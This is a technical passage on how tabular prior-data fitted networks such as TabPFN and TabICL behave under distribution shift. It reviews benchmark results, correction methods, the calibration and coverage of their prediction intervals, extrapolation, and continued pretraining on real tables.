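Most PFN priors draw context and query from the same process, as Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN*. A shifted pair is therefore out-of-prior data, even if the context alone would be ordinary. In the label-shift example, a process in which half the patients are ill has a probability of about $10^{-17}$ of producing ten or fewer ill patients in a query of 100. The evidence of the shift is the count across the whole query, which a PFN does not use because it normally predicts each row on its own, and a single patient with a positive test looks completely normal.

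### What exact inference could recover

Covariate shift is the easiest case for an exact Bayesian if the prior contains the true rule and treats it as independent of the feature distribution, as the rural hospital example showed. If the prior lacks the true rule, the Bayesian is no longer protected from the shift. In the earlier example of a squared feature under a linear prior, a context with features between 0 and 1 leads to a line with slope 0.75. At a query of 2, the line predicts 1.5, but the true mean is 4.

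Under label shift, an exact Bayesian who knows the new class proportions can correct the prediction directly:

$$p_{\text{query}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{context}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{query}}(y)}{p_{\text{context}}(y)}$$

For a patient with a positive test, the odds of illness are 9 to 1 in the context. The correction divides these odds by nine, which gives a 50% probability of illness. The new proportions of ill and healthy patients can also be estimated from unlabelled query rows. If 18% of query patients test positive and the test's error rates have not changed, then 10% of query patients must be ill.

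That calculation assumes label shift. Covariate shift could also produce a query set in which 18% test positive, and then a positive test would still mean a 90% chance of illness. With a single yes/no feature, no number of unlabelled rows can distinguish the two explanations, so the predicted chance of illness depends on how probable each kind of shift is under the prior. More features sometimes help, because under label shift the query set's feature distribution must be a mixture of the distributions already seen in each class.

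Exact inference has the least information to work with under concept shift. In the blood-test example, the query's features have the same distribution as the context's, so only labelled query rows could reveal the new threshold. A prior can still help if it describes how rules change. If the threshold was 100 in 2021, 98 in 2022 and 96 in 2023, a model whose prior includes steady trends would predict about 94 for 2024, while a model whose prior assumes one rule for the whole table would estimate about 98.

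### When the query's features are evidence about the task

Exact inference can also go wrong under covariate shift for a reason that most accounts of PFNs leave out. The usual formula weights each task by its probability given the context, $p(t \mid D)$. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that pretraining aims at a different distribution. The network also receives the query's features $x$, and the best prediction uses them to update the weights of the tasks:

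$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D, x)\, dt$$

They call this the query-updated predictive, and the version with $p(t \mid D)$ the context-updated predictive.

Suppose that tasks A and B are equally likely given the context. For the query row, A gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.2. The context-updated predictive is the average, 0.55. Now suppose a row with these features is 99 times as likely under A as under B. By Bayes' theorem, the weights become 0.99 and 0.01, and the query-updated predictive is 0.893.

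The two predictives agree if the prior draws the feature distribution and the labelling rule independently, a property that Kobialka and colleagues call separability. Nagler assumed it for the early PFN priors. Kobialka and colleagues prove that it fails even for a simple linear causal model in which the generator picks the label node at random. It also fails when a prior mixes two generators that differ in both their feature distributions and their rules, as the first TabPFN's prior does with causal models and random networks. (The $\log(1/w)$ bound on the loss of exact inference relied on the same independence. Without it, the bound can fail on a table whose features fit another task much better.)

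To check the theory, they pretrained a TabICL network on a small prior for which they could compute both the query-updated and context-updated predictives exactly. With contexts of two rows, the network's outputs followed the query-updated predictive. When they instead drew each query label from a fresh task, chosen according to the context alone, the network learned the context-updated predictive. Measuring the ordinary network's approximation error against the context-updated predictive would have made the error look about 95 times too large here.

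Using the query's features is correct when they are informative about the rule, but under covariate shift they may not be. Suppose the two tasks have a single feature with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 in task A and on 0 in task B. A query at 5.1 is then about 99 times as likely under A as under B, and a query at 10 is about 13,000 times as likely. If the query is far away only because it comes from another hospital, its position is no reason to believe A's rule, but exact inference under this prior treats it as strong evidence for that rule.

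More context reduces the problem. If B is the true task, each context row adds on average 0.5 nats of evidence for B from its feature alone, so about nine more rows offset the effect of a query at 5.1, and 19 offset that of a query at 10. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the difference between the predictives vanishes for typical queries if the posterior concentrates on one task, but a query far from the context may need many more rows.

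If the true task is missing from the prior, the problem can persist however large the context grows. The posterior favours the task with the smallest total divergence, which is the sum of its feature and label divergences. Suppose one task predicts the labels perfectly but its feature distribution is off by 0.5 nats per row, while another is off by 0.2 nats on the labels and 0.1 on the features. The posterior favours the second task because its total is only 0.3 nats, even though it predicts the labels worse. Kobialka and colleagues prove that this loss in label prediction can be arbitrarily large, and that a separable prior avoids it. They suggest drawing one causal model for the features and an independent one for the label.

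A separable prior would also prevent unlabelled rows from improving the predictions. Kobialka and colleagues pretrained a variant called SemiTabICL that accepts extra unlabelled rows alongside the context. With 16 to 96 labelled rows from real tables, it was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the same model without the unlabelled rows. No one yet knows whether the PFNs in general use gain or lose from non-separable priors, because a fair test would require retraining one of them at full scale with a separable version of its prior.

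### Losses on real tables

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how much nine pretrained models lose under shift. They used three datasets from TableShift, a public benchmark that supplies one set of test rows like the context and another set from a different group:

| Dataset | Label | Difference in the shifted rows | Context rows | Ordinary test rows | Shifted test rows |
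|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood Lead | high lead level in a child's blood | household poverty | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| HELOC | repayment of a home-equity credit line | label proportions | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
| Voting | turnout in US presidential elections | Southern states | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

The AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the shifted rows, depending on the dataset. The losses were largest on Childhood Lead and smallest on Voting. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model lost accuracy on every dataset, but they also report a few slightly negative gaps, which would mean small improvements.

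No model was clearly the most robust on all three datasets. On HELOC, TabICL and TabICLv2 had the highest AUC on the shifted rows despite middling results on ordinary rows. On Childhood Lead, TabPFN v2 and TabPFN-3 were ahead on both sets of rows, and the TabICL models had larger losses. Mitra, whose prior combines causal graphs with decision trees, had the largest losses on both datasets. It accepts at most 10,000 context rows, so it could not use the whole context of Childhood Lead, but HELOC is far below that limit. Two of the nine models, LimiX and Google's TabFM, were too demanding to run on Voting.

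The study also groups the models by whether their pretraining data were real or synthetic, but the grouping is unreliable. It lists TabPFN-3, TabFM and TabPFN-2.5 under real data. However, Prior Labs' report describes TabPFN-3's training data as synthetic, the study's own text describes TabFM's the same way, and the TabPFN-2.5 model card, Hugging Face's *Model Overview*, says that model was trained purely on synthetic datasets.

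The HELOC results need particular caution. Under pure label shift, a fixed model's expected AUC does not change, because AUC measures how often the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the distribution of features within each class stays the same. A real drop in AUC on HELOC would therefore mean that something besides the label proportions changed. The ordinary test set also has only 278 rows. At an AUC of 0.72, the standard error is about 0.03, half the largest gap in the study, even if the classes are balanced.

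Averages can also hide larger differences between groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN within and across three US states. Its mean score fell from 79.6 within a state to 78.2 across states, and its score for the worst-served subgroup fell from 66.8 to 64.2. The worst subgroup was already almost 13 points below the mean within a state, so moving to another state explains little of the gap.

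Loza and colleagues did not test conventional models, so their results don't show whether PFNs are more fragile than those models. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark from Prior Labs and several universities, makes that comparison with 11 models on 142 datasets. Some datasets are split randomly, some by time, so that the query rows are later than the context rows, and some by group, so that the query rows come from groups, such as hospitals, that are absent from the context. The three pretrained models, TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT, remained competitive on temporal splits up to 100,000 rows. On grouped splits, they did worse than boosted trees and also worse than neural networks trained on each table.

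One possible reason is that a PFN whose prior treats rows as independent makes overconfident predictions for new groups. Ten thousand patients from 20 hospitals give plenty of evidence about patients but only 20 examples of how hospitals differ. The benchmark tested TabPFN-2.6, so its results do not measure the effect of the grouped synthetic tables that Prior Labs added for TabPFN-3.5.

### Which shifts hurt TabPFN v2 most

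Cheng and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with six conventional models on nine numerical datasets with shifted test rows, using up to 50,000 rows. TabPFN v2 had an average rank of 4.25 across four performance measures, the same as two neural networks and well behind CatBoost (2.00) and XGBoost (2.25). XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both concept shift and covariate shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift, which fits the theory because covariate shift does not change the rule linking features to the target. However, the contexts were up to five times as large as those in TabPFN v2's main tests, so its poor rank may partly reflect table size.

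They also removed columns from the query rows and filled the gaps with substitute values, as a user might when a sensor fails after the context has been collected. The average accuracies on tables with two classes were:

| Columns removed | TabPFN v2 | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.869 | 0.842 |
| 20% | 0.809 | 0.834 | 0.766 |
| 40% | 0.725 | 0.764 | 0.624 |
| 60% | 0.635 | 0.714 | 0.581 |
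| All | 0.483 | 0.537 | 0.467 |

TabPFN v2 lost more accuracy than CatBoost but less than XGBoost at every level of column removal. In regression, it held up better than every competitor except a simple neural network. Its error rose from 0.93 with all columns to 1.32 with none, while CatBoost's rose from 0.90 to 2.57. Cheng and colleagues' description of this as "heightened vulnerability" is therefore too strong.

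The most extreme label shift is a query class that never occurs in the context. No model in the comparison can predict such a class, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether the predicted probabilities differ on rows from that class. TabPFN v2 separated new classes from known ones with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.67 (0.5 is chance) on four datasets.

On ordinary test rows, TabPFN v2 did well on accuracy and AUC but worse on measures that give rare classes equal weight, so Cheng and colleagues recommend it for balanced classes. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2.5 in Open Environments* recommends its successor, TabPFN-2.5, for imbalanced classes, so a weakness of one version may not carry over to the next. Both papers find that TabPFN suits covariate shift.

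### Errors in the data

Data errors cause a shift when they affect the query and the context differently. Papastergios and Gounaris (2025), in *Out in the Wild*, tested TabPFN v2 on 67 real classification tables to which they had added errors. They deleted values, multiplied numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 as a mistaken unit conversion would, or swapped categories within a column. The errors affected 10%, 20% or 40% of the rows and about a fifth of the columns. In one setting both the context and the query contained errors, and in another only the query did.

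The study examined the network's embeddings, the internal vectors from which it computes its predictions, but did not measure the predictions themselves. Corrupted rows moved far from their original embeddings even when errors were rare. The embeddings of clean rows also changed, and the changes grew with the share of corrupted rows. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings could still separate the classes of clean rows after deletions and scaling errors, but did worse after category swaps. TabPFN v2's pretraining included missing values, which may explain part of this difference.

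In most settings, a clean context kept the embeddings closer to those from error-free data, and cleaning helped most with category errors. These results suggest that, at least for the embeddings, cleaning the context is better than leaving the same errors in both parts of the table, even though a clean context and a corrupted query follow different distributions. A corrupted context row can affect every prediction, whereas an error in a query row mainly affects the prediction for that row.

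### Rescaling the class probabilities

One correction for label shift, DistPFN, changes only the network's output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, found that TabPFN's predictions are often biased towards the most common class in the context. Their method reduces the influence of the context's class frequencies. It needs neither further training nor an estimate of the class proportions in the query, whereas earlier corrections, as Lee notes in slides on the method, need one or the other.

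Papernotes (2026), a website that summarises papers, gives the rule as

$$\tilde{p}(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\hat{p}(y)^2}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\hat{p}(y)$ is the network's probability for class $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the frequency of that class in the context. Suppose 10% of the context patients are ill and the network gives a query patient a 30% probability of illness. The score for illness is $0.3^2/0.1 = 0.9$, and the score for health is $0.7^2/0.9 = 0.54$. After rescaling so that the two add up to one, the probability of illness is 62%, and the predicted class changes from healthy to ill.

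The exact correction for label shift multiplies the predicted odds by the odds of illness in the query and divides them by the odds in the context. The odds in the query are unknown, so DistPFN assumes they equal the network's predicted odds for the one patient being classified. In the example, the exact answer would be 79% if half the query patients were ill and 30% if the proportions had not changed, but DistPFN gives 62% in both cases.

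The rule can also move a prediction in the wrong direction. In the earlier label-shift table, the context is balanced and only 10% of the query patients are ill. For a positive test, the network predicts 90%, which is correct for the context, and DistPFN raises this to 98.8%, although the right answer for the query is 50%. For a negative test, DistPFN lowers the prediction from 10% to 1.2%, which happens to be right. With a balanced context, the division has no effect, and squaring moves every prediction closer to 0% or 100%.

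On more than 250 real datasets, Lee and colleagues report substantial improvements under label shift and strong results without it. A variant, DistPFN-T, adjusts the strength of the correction according to how much the prediction differs from the context's class frequencies. According to Papernotes, the researchers created the shift by copying rows of rare classes in the context and leaving the query unchanged. This makes the context's class frequencies misleading, which favors a method that discounts them. The correction can also improve accuracy while making the probabilities worse. In odds form, the rule counts the evidence from a patient's features twice, so it would make a well-calibrated network overconfident.

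### A prior over changing causal models

Another repair puts the shift into the prior. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, retrained the first TabPFN's design on synthetic tables in which the rules change over time. To make a table, their generator:

1. draws a structural causal model, as in the ordinary TabPFN prior;
2. draws a series of time periods and a number of rows for each;
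3. draws a second causal model, which takes the time period as input and outputs changes to some of the connection strengths in the main model;
4. generates the rows of each period with that period's strengths, and records the period alongside each row.

A separate causal model generates the changes, so they can follow a trend and affect several connections together. They can produce covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and mixtures of them. The prior can then include tables in which a diagnosis threshold moves steadily, which the ordinary prior represents as one fixed rule plus noise. The user has to supply the time period of every row.

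Helli and colleagues tested the model on 18 datasets that change over time, eight synthetic and ten real. Its average accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest competing methods, and its average AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. The competitors included the ordinary TabPFN, boosted trees and several methods designed for distribution shift. This is a strong result, because earlier benchmarks had found that such specialised methods did not consistently beat ordinary training. However, the researchers built the eight synthetic datasets themselves for this purpose.

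A later test by Nguyen and colleagues was much less favourable. On 14 datasets, Drift-Resilient TabPFN did not close the gap between ordinary and shifted rows, and every harmful shift remained harmful. They report an average of −1.4 percentage points on shifted data, and −2.2 points on the datasets where the shift was harmful. These figures appear to be the change in accuracy when the drift-resilient model replaces the ordinary one, since they add that it made results measurably worse on three datasets, but they could also be the loss that remained after the replacement.

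The three datasets with worse results were PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, all image datasets. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A move from photographs to sketches is not a gradual change over time, so it probably lies outside the prior of Drift-Resilient TabPFN as well. The test therefore shows that the model does not help with every kind of shift, but it doesn't contradict the gains on data that drift over time. Since a user may not know which kind of shift has occurred, Nguyen and colleagues recommend running an alarm for harmful shifts, such as their CALD method, before relying on an adapted model.

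## How confident the predictions are when they are wrong

A wrong prediction does less harm if its stated confidence is low, because the user can ignore it or collect more data. PFNs have a reputation for making confident errors on data outside their prior. Measurements support this in some settings and contradict it in others. Most of these measurements use data that nobody has shown to lie outside the prior.

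### Coverage, the interval score and calibration error

For numerical labels, the simplest measure is coverage, the share of labels that fall inside the network's prediction intervals. If its 90% intervals contain only 75% of the labels, they are too narrow and the network is overconfident, whereas intervals that contain 99% are too wide.

Good coverage doesn't make intervals useful. A forecaster could give an infinitely wide interval for 90% of the rows and an empty one for the rest, and coverage would be exactly 90%. The interval score therefore penalises width as well as misses. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ that should contain the label $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

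$$S = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(L-y)\,\mathbf{1}[y<L] + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-U)\,\mathbf{1}[y>U]$$

and lower is better. At the 95% level, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so missing the label by one unit costs as much as 40 units of width. If the label is 21, an interval from 10 to 20 scores 50, while an interval from 8 to 22 scores 14.

When the predicted distribution is normal and correct, the width of a 95% interval makes up 84% of the expected score and penalties for misses make up the other 16%. A much larger share from misses suggests overconfidence, and a much smaller one suggests excess caution. Heavy-tailed errors can also raise the share from misses.

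For classification, the usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by their predicted probability, finds the gap in each group between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and averages the sizes of these gaps, weighted by group size. The result doesn't show the direction of the error, so 0.04 can mean probabilities that are 4 percentage points too extreme or too cautious. It is also too high on small test sets. If 30 rows each have a true probability of 80% and the network predicts exactly that, chance alone produces an average gap of about 6 points.

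### Two sources of false confidence

On data from the prior, the hidden label follows the exact posterior predictive distribution, so a 90% interval from that distribution contains the label 90% of the time. A well-trained PFN comes close to this coverage. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict upper and lower bounds on the average outcome of a treatment when the data omit a confounder. On held-out datasets from the prior, the network's 90% intervals covered 90.3% of the upper bounds and 89.5% of the lower bounds.

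Average coverage over the prior can hide poor coverage on rare tasks. If the intervals cover 91% of labels on common tasks but only 41% on a rare family that makes up 2% of the prior, overall coverage is still 90%.

When the prior does not include the true task, even exact inference can become overconfident, because the posterior concentrates on a wrong task. For example, the earlier prior of straight lines through the origin does not cover labels that are the square of the feature. With 100 rows between −1 and 1 and a fixed noise level of 0.1, the 95% interval at a query of 3 is only about 0.44 wide and lies near zero, but the true mean is 9. The overconfident Gaussian process on a step function is another example.

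On datasets that rarely occur in pretraining, a network can also be more confident than the exact posterior justifies. A broader prior reduces overconfidence that comes from the prior itself, but correcting this second kind also requires more training on the rare datasets or a different architecture. Telling the two apart requires the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for the large priors behind TabPFN.

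### TabPFN-2.5 against Gaussian processes

In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared the 95% intervals of TabPFN-2.5 with those of Gaussian processes. They tested both on six mathematical functions with 4 to 40 inputs, using two noise levels and either 10 or 40 context rows per input, and on two real datasets, Elevators and Pumadyn. The Gaussian processes used the default settings of the researchers' own software.

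The table gives medians over 20 runs, using the lower noise level for the functions. Errors, widths and misses are measured in standard deviations of the label, so always predicting the mean would give an error of 1.

| Problem (inputs, context rows) | Model | Error | Width part of score | Misses part of score | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank (10, 100) | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.512 | 2.270 | 0.190 | 8% |
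| | Gaussian process | 0.011 | 0.111 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Buckling (4, 40) | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.419 | 0.655 | 0.001 | 0% |
| | Gaussian process | 0.174 | 0.044 | 1.523 | 97% |
| Ackley (10, 400) | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.210 | 0.791 | 0.202 | 20% |
| | Gaussian process | 0.213 | 0.881 | 0.192 | 18% |
| Elevators (18, 180) | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.336 | 1.274 | 0.317 | 20% |
| | Gaussian process | 0.381 | 1.292 | 0.768 | 37% |

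On Griewank, TabPFN's error was almost 50 times as large as the Gaussian process's, but TabPFN was not overconfident. Its intervals were 2.3 wide, and normally distributed errors of 0.512 would need intervals about 2.0 wide. Griewank is a bowl with small ripples. On its usual range of −600 to 600, the ripples are negligible and the function is almost exactly a sum of squares, which suits a Gaussian process whose prior favours smooth functions. TabPFN didn't find this structure in 100 rows.

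On Buckling, the Gaussian process was the overconfident model. Its intervals were 0.044 wide, about 15 times too narrow for its typical error, which required a width of about 0.68. Its predictions were still closer to the truth on average than TabPFN's, so a user who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model with the worse intervals. The default software estimates the Gaussian process's settings, such as its length scales and noise level, from the same 40 rows and then treats them as known. Exact Bayesian inference would average over plausible settings, which usually widens the intervals, so the prior is not the only cause of this failure.

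In nearly all the simulated settings, misses made up less than 16% of TabPFN's score, which suggests that its intervals were slightly cautious. The main exception was Ackley with ten inputs and 400 rows. The intervals were most clearly cautious when the data had little noise. On Wing Weight, a function with ten inputs, TabPFN's error with 400 rows was 0.013. Intervals about 0.05 wide would have fit that error, but TabPFN's were 0.082 wide, and misses added almost nothing to the score. On the two real datasets, misses made up between 20% and 22% of the score at every context size, which suggests slight overconfidence or heavy-tailed errors.

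Johnson and colleagues also found that TabPFN's interval scores varied less between runs than its errors did, so its intervals stayed reasonable even in runs with poor predictions. They improved the Gaussian process on two functions by changing its kernel, the part of its prior that sets how smooth the functions are, but changing TabPFN's settings did not meaningfully improve its results.

The study does not test extrapolation, because no single feature in the test rows takes values well beyond those in the context. For the functions, it drew 5,000 test rows from the input range with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly. For the real datasets, it took test rows from the same tables as the context. Test rows can still be far from any context row, since 100 points leave most of a ten-dimensional box empty.

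### Coverage on rows like the context

*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured coverage directly, and its results were less favourable to TabPFN. It took the smallest region that holds 95% of TabPFN's predicted probability and measured the share of labels that fell inside it. On nine examples, this share ranged from 88.2% to 94.5%. In the worst case, 11.8% of labels fell outside the region, more than twice the expected 5%.

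The study also tried conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled rows to adjust the size of the regions. Whatever the network's prior, this guarantees the intended coverage on average if the new rows come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The conformal versions had coverage between 94.6% and 95.6%. The adjustment was small on some examples, but on one, the shortest conformal intervals were twice as long as TabPFN's own regions. Overconfidence this large can occur on ordinary data, so part of it may be unrelated to the prior.

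TabPFN's intervals came closer to their target coverage in an engineering test. *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) reconstructs soil layers from a few cone penetration tests, in which engineers push a probe into the ground and record the resistance. On synthetic cross-sections, TabPFN's 90% intervals covered 89.2% of the values, while kriging, the Gaussian process method that geologists use, covered 90.8%. TabPFN's intervals were narrower and had the best interval score at all four levels tested. They also widened near layer boundaries and between probes, as a user would want. A neural network built for this task, with a common technique for estimating uncertainty, covered only 13.9%.

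### Predictions beyond the observed range

TabPFN's regression models divide the number line into bins and predict a probability for each bin, as in classification. In the design Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021, each bin is equally likely under the prior, and the two outermost bins have tails that extend to infinity. TabPFN v2 applies the bins to labels rescaled so that those in the context have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

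This output can place probability above the largest label in the context, which a decision tree that averages context labels cannot do, but it loses resolution at the extremes. With 1,000 bins, the two outermost bins cover the lowest and highest 0.1% of pretraining labels. The network can make either bin more likely, but it cannot indicate where in the bin the label lies, because the tail has a fixed shape. A steady trend reaches these bins quickly. If the context labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a label of 2 is already 5.2 standard deviations above their mean.

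The training data limit predictions outside the observed label range more tightly than the bins do. Suppose 100 context rows and one query row come from the same process and all their labels differ. The query label has a 1/101 chance of being the largest and the same chance of being the smallest, so about 2% of query labels fall outside the range of the context labels. With 1,000 context rows, only 0.2% do. A network trained on random splits therefore learns that such labels are rare and that most of them lie only slightly outside the range.

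*From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts TabPFN v2 to forecasting as TabPFN-TS, reports that when a trend continued past the observed labels, the predictions stayed within or close to the range of those labels. The paper attributes this to pretraining on random splits, not to treating forecasting as a regression problem.

A test of TabPFN-2.5 found more ability to extrapolate. *TabularMath* (2026) builds tables from programs that solve school maths problems, then tests models on queries whose answers lie beyond the range of the training labels. TabPFN-2.5 had a median $R^2$ of 0.76 on these queries, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average of the true answers. It was the only one of nine tabular methods with a positive median, and always predicting the largest training label scored −1.67. The binned output therefore does not prevent real extrapolation.

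However, only 7.8% of the answers beyond the range were exactly correct, and none were in 70 of the 100 groups of problems. An $R^2$ of 0.76 corresponds to a typical error of about half a standard deviation of the true answers. An error of this size may be acceptable if the intervals are wide enough, but neither $R^2$ nor the share of exact answers measures their width.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of confidence in extrapolation in *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* They gave TabPFN v2 and a Gaussian process contexts with a single feature between −1 and 1, then tested them on values as far out as −4.5 and 4.5. The Gaussian process's intervals had coverage below 72% on a linear function and below 9% on a quadratic one. TabPFN's intervals were wider, and their coverage was closer to the intended level.

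A Gaussian process is a weak comparison on this task. With the usual kernels, its prediction far from the data returns to the average and its interval levels off at a fixed width. A quadratic that reaches 1 at the edge of the context reaches about 20 at x = 4.5, so it eventually leaves any fixed interval. Coverage closer to the target than the Gaussian process's, which is below 9%, is some evidence against extreme overconfidence, but it doesn't establish that the intervals are reliable.

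Forecasts, where every query row comes later than the context, provide evidence of overconfidence. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) measured the coverage of TabPFN-TS's 20% to 80% intervals on electricity prices, solar energy and air quality. The intervals often contained too few values, mostly at the low and middle levels. ApolloPFN, which the paper introduces, did better on electricity prices, although the two models were about equally good at the 80% level. Because the overconfidence is worst in the narrow intervals, it matters less to a user who relies on wide ones to plan for extremes.

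These tests used TabPFN v2 and TabPFN-2.5. TabPFN-3's prior includes query rows outside the context's range, so the argument from random splits applies less strongly to it, and its coverage on such rows could be better or worse.

### Probabilities on real tables

PFNs are well calibrated on average on ordinary classification tables. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.043 for TabPFN and 0.042 for TabICL over 49 datasets. Small test sets may account for part of this error.

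The same study shows that calibration can get much worse while accuracy stays high. When the researchers replaced TabICL's output step with a classifier that compares each row's internal vector to a typical vector for each class, accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.4%, but the calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.463. A PFN that stays accurate on unusual data may therefore give unreliable probabilities. Many of the results on shifted data include only accuracy or AUC, which do not measure calibration.

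Prior-fitted networks are not necessarily overconfident on inputs that look nothing like ordinary tables. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) used TabPFN to classify embeddings that other pretrained networks had computed from inputs such as images. TabPFN had the best average rank of the methods compared on both log loss and calibration error, although logistic regression was slightly more accurate. The main results use embeddings reduced to 96 columns. TabPFN's calibration was worse with all the original columns, which suggests that the table's size mattered more than its origin.

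Credit data provide the clearest evidence of a consistent error in one direction. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* compares the average predicted probability of default with the observed default rate on 14 datasets:

| Model | Observed minus predicted default rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | +1.42 |
| TabICLv2 | +0.68 |
| Logistic regression | +0.08 |
| CatBoost | −1.27 |

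TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets and TabICLv2 on 13. If overprediction and underprediction were equally likely, all 14 datasets would show underprediction about once in 16,000 tries. At the average default rate of 22.1%, 10,000 loans would produce 2,210 defaults, and TabPFN-3 would predict about 140 fewer. A bank that used these predictions to set aside capital for expected losses would set aside too little, though a bank that only ranks applicants would not notice the error.

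Logistic regression's near-zero bias is weaker evidence in its favour than it looks, because its fitting procedure makes the average prediction on the training rows match the observed rate unless strong regularisation interferes. A matching average does not show that the predictions for individual borrowers are accurate. The TabPFN and TabICL models had the best Brier scores (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) despite their bias.

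The review doesn't identify the cause. Defaults were the minority class in every dataset, so the underprediction fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that TabPFN favours the most common class. Pretraining also penalises such a small error very little. If the true default rate is 22.1% for every borrower and the network predicts 20.7%, the extra loss is about 0.0006 nats per row. The bias could therefore be ordinary approximation error rather than the result of a mismatch between the loan data and the prior. The review recommends recalibrating the probabilities before using them for capital or provisions.

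The same models tended to underpredict defaults, but they showed little overall bias in predicting the share of a loan that the lender loses after a default. The average difference over seven datasets was 0.35 percentage points for TabPFN-3 and 0.17 for TabICLv2, although TabPFN-3 underpredicted the share by 2.9 points on one of them.

Clinical studies have also had mixed results, finding TabPFN well calibrated in some settings and less well calibrated when the outcome is rare. These studies could compare predictions only with observed outcomes, which are a noisy measure of true risk. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses a preregistered analysis to compare the predictions of TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with the known true risk of simulated patients.

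### Confidence on tasks known to be outside the prior

None of these studies shows that its data fall outside the network's prior, so they only indirectly test the networks' reputation for overconfidence. Soil profiles and loan books, for example, may be well within the prior. Javurek and colleagues warn that a substantial mismatch with the prior can miscalibrate their network's intervals, but they report coverage only for data that match it.

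The closest thing to a direct test is the simulation by Melnychuk and colleagues, in which CausalPFN was severely overconfident under strong confounding. But it was overconfident about a treatment effect, and it might still predict the labels of individual rows with good coverage.

A direct test for labels would be to pretrain a PFN on a prior small enough for exact inference, draw tasks from outside that prior, and measure the coverage of both the network and the exact posterior. The cause would be the prior if both had low coverage, and approximation error if only the network did. The network could also have better coverage than the exact posterior, as the accurate predictions on the sloped sine curve suggest. Müller and colleagues had most of what this test needs in their experiments with sine curves and step functions, but they compared the shapes of the predictions and did not report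 coverage.

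## Whether pretraining on real tables helps

Many of the errors described so far come from differences between synthetic and real tables, so several research groups have tried pretraining on real ones.

### What real tables do to the prior

Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the pretraining datasets comes from a collection of real tables and the rest from a synthetic generator. The prior is then a mixture:

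$$p_{\text{mix}}(t) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{synthetic}}(t) + \lambda\,p_{\text{real}}(t)$$

The $\log(1/w)$ bound shows that exact inference risks little with such a mixture. If $\lambda$ is one half, every synthetic task keeps half its weight, so the bound on its total excess loss over the whole table rises by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The bound can fall by much more than that for tasks that are common in the real collection. If a kind of task has a weight of $10^{-9}$ in the synthetic prior but makes up a thousandth of the real half, its bound falls from 20.7 nats to 7.6.

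Under exact inference, pretraining on real tables helps only with tasks that resemble those tables, which tend to come from public repositories such as OpenML and Kaggle. A trained network could also improve on other tables if it learns features that most real tables share, such as rounded numbers and extreme values. But it could do worse on them than a network trained only on synthetic data, because half of its training was on real tables unlike them.

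The collection is also finite, so a network that met its training objective perfectly would be useless on new tables. If the prior consisted of 71 known tables, an exact Bayesian predictor would identify the table from a few context rows and look up the missing labels, with near-zero loss on those 71 tables. Designers therefore need the network to learn what the tables have in common without memorising them.

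### Continued pretraining on 71 tables

Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-TabPFN*, continued the pretraining of TabPFN v2 on 71 real tables selected by hand from OpenML and Kaggle. At each step, they drew up to 20,000 rows from one table, gave the network 60% of them as context and computed the loss on the other 40%. They trained for 20,000 steps, using each table about 280 times.

To keep the network from forgetting what it had learned from synthetic data, they used a very low learning rate and added a penalty for moving the weights $w$ away from their starting values $w^0$:

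$$\Omega(w) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w - w^0\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.003$$

If each of the network's 7 million weights moved by 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.01 nats.

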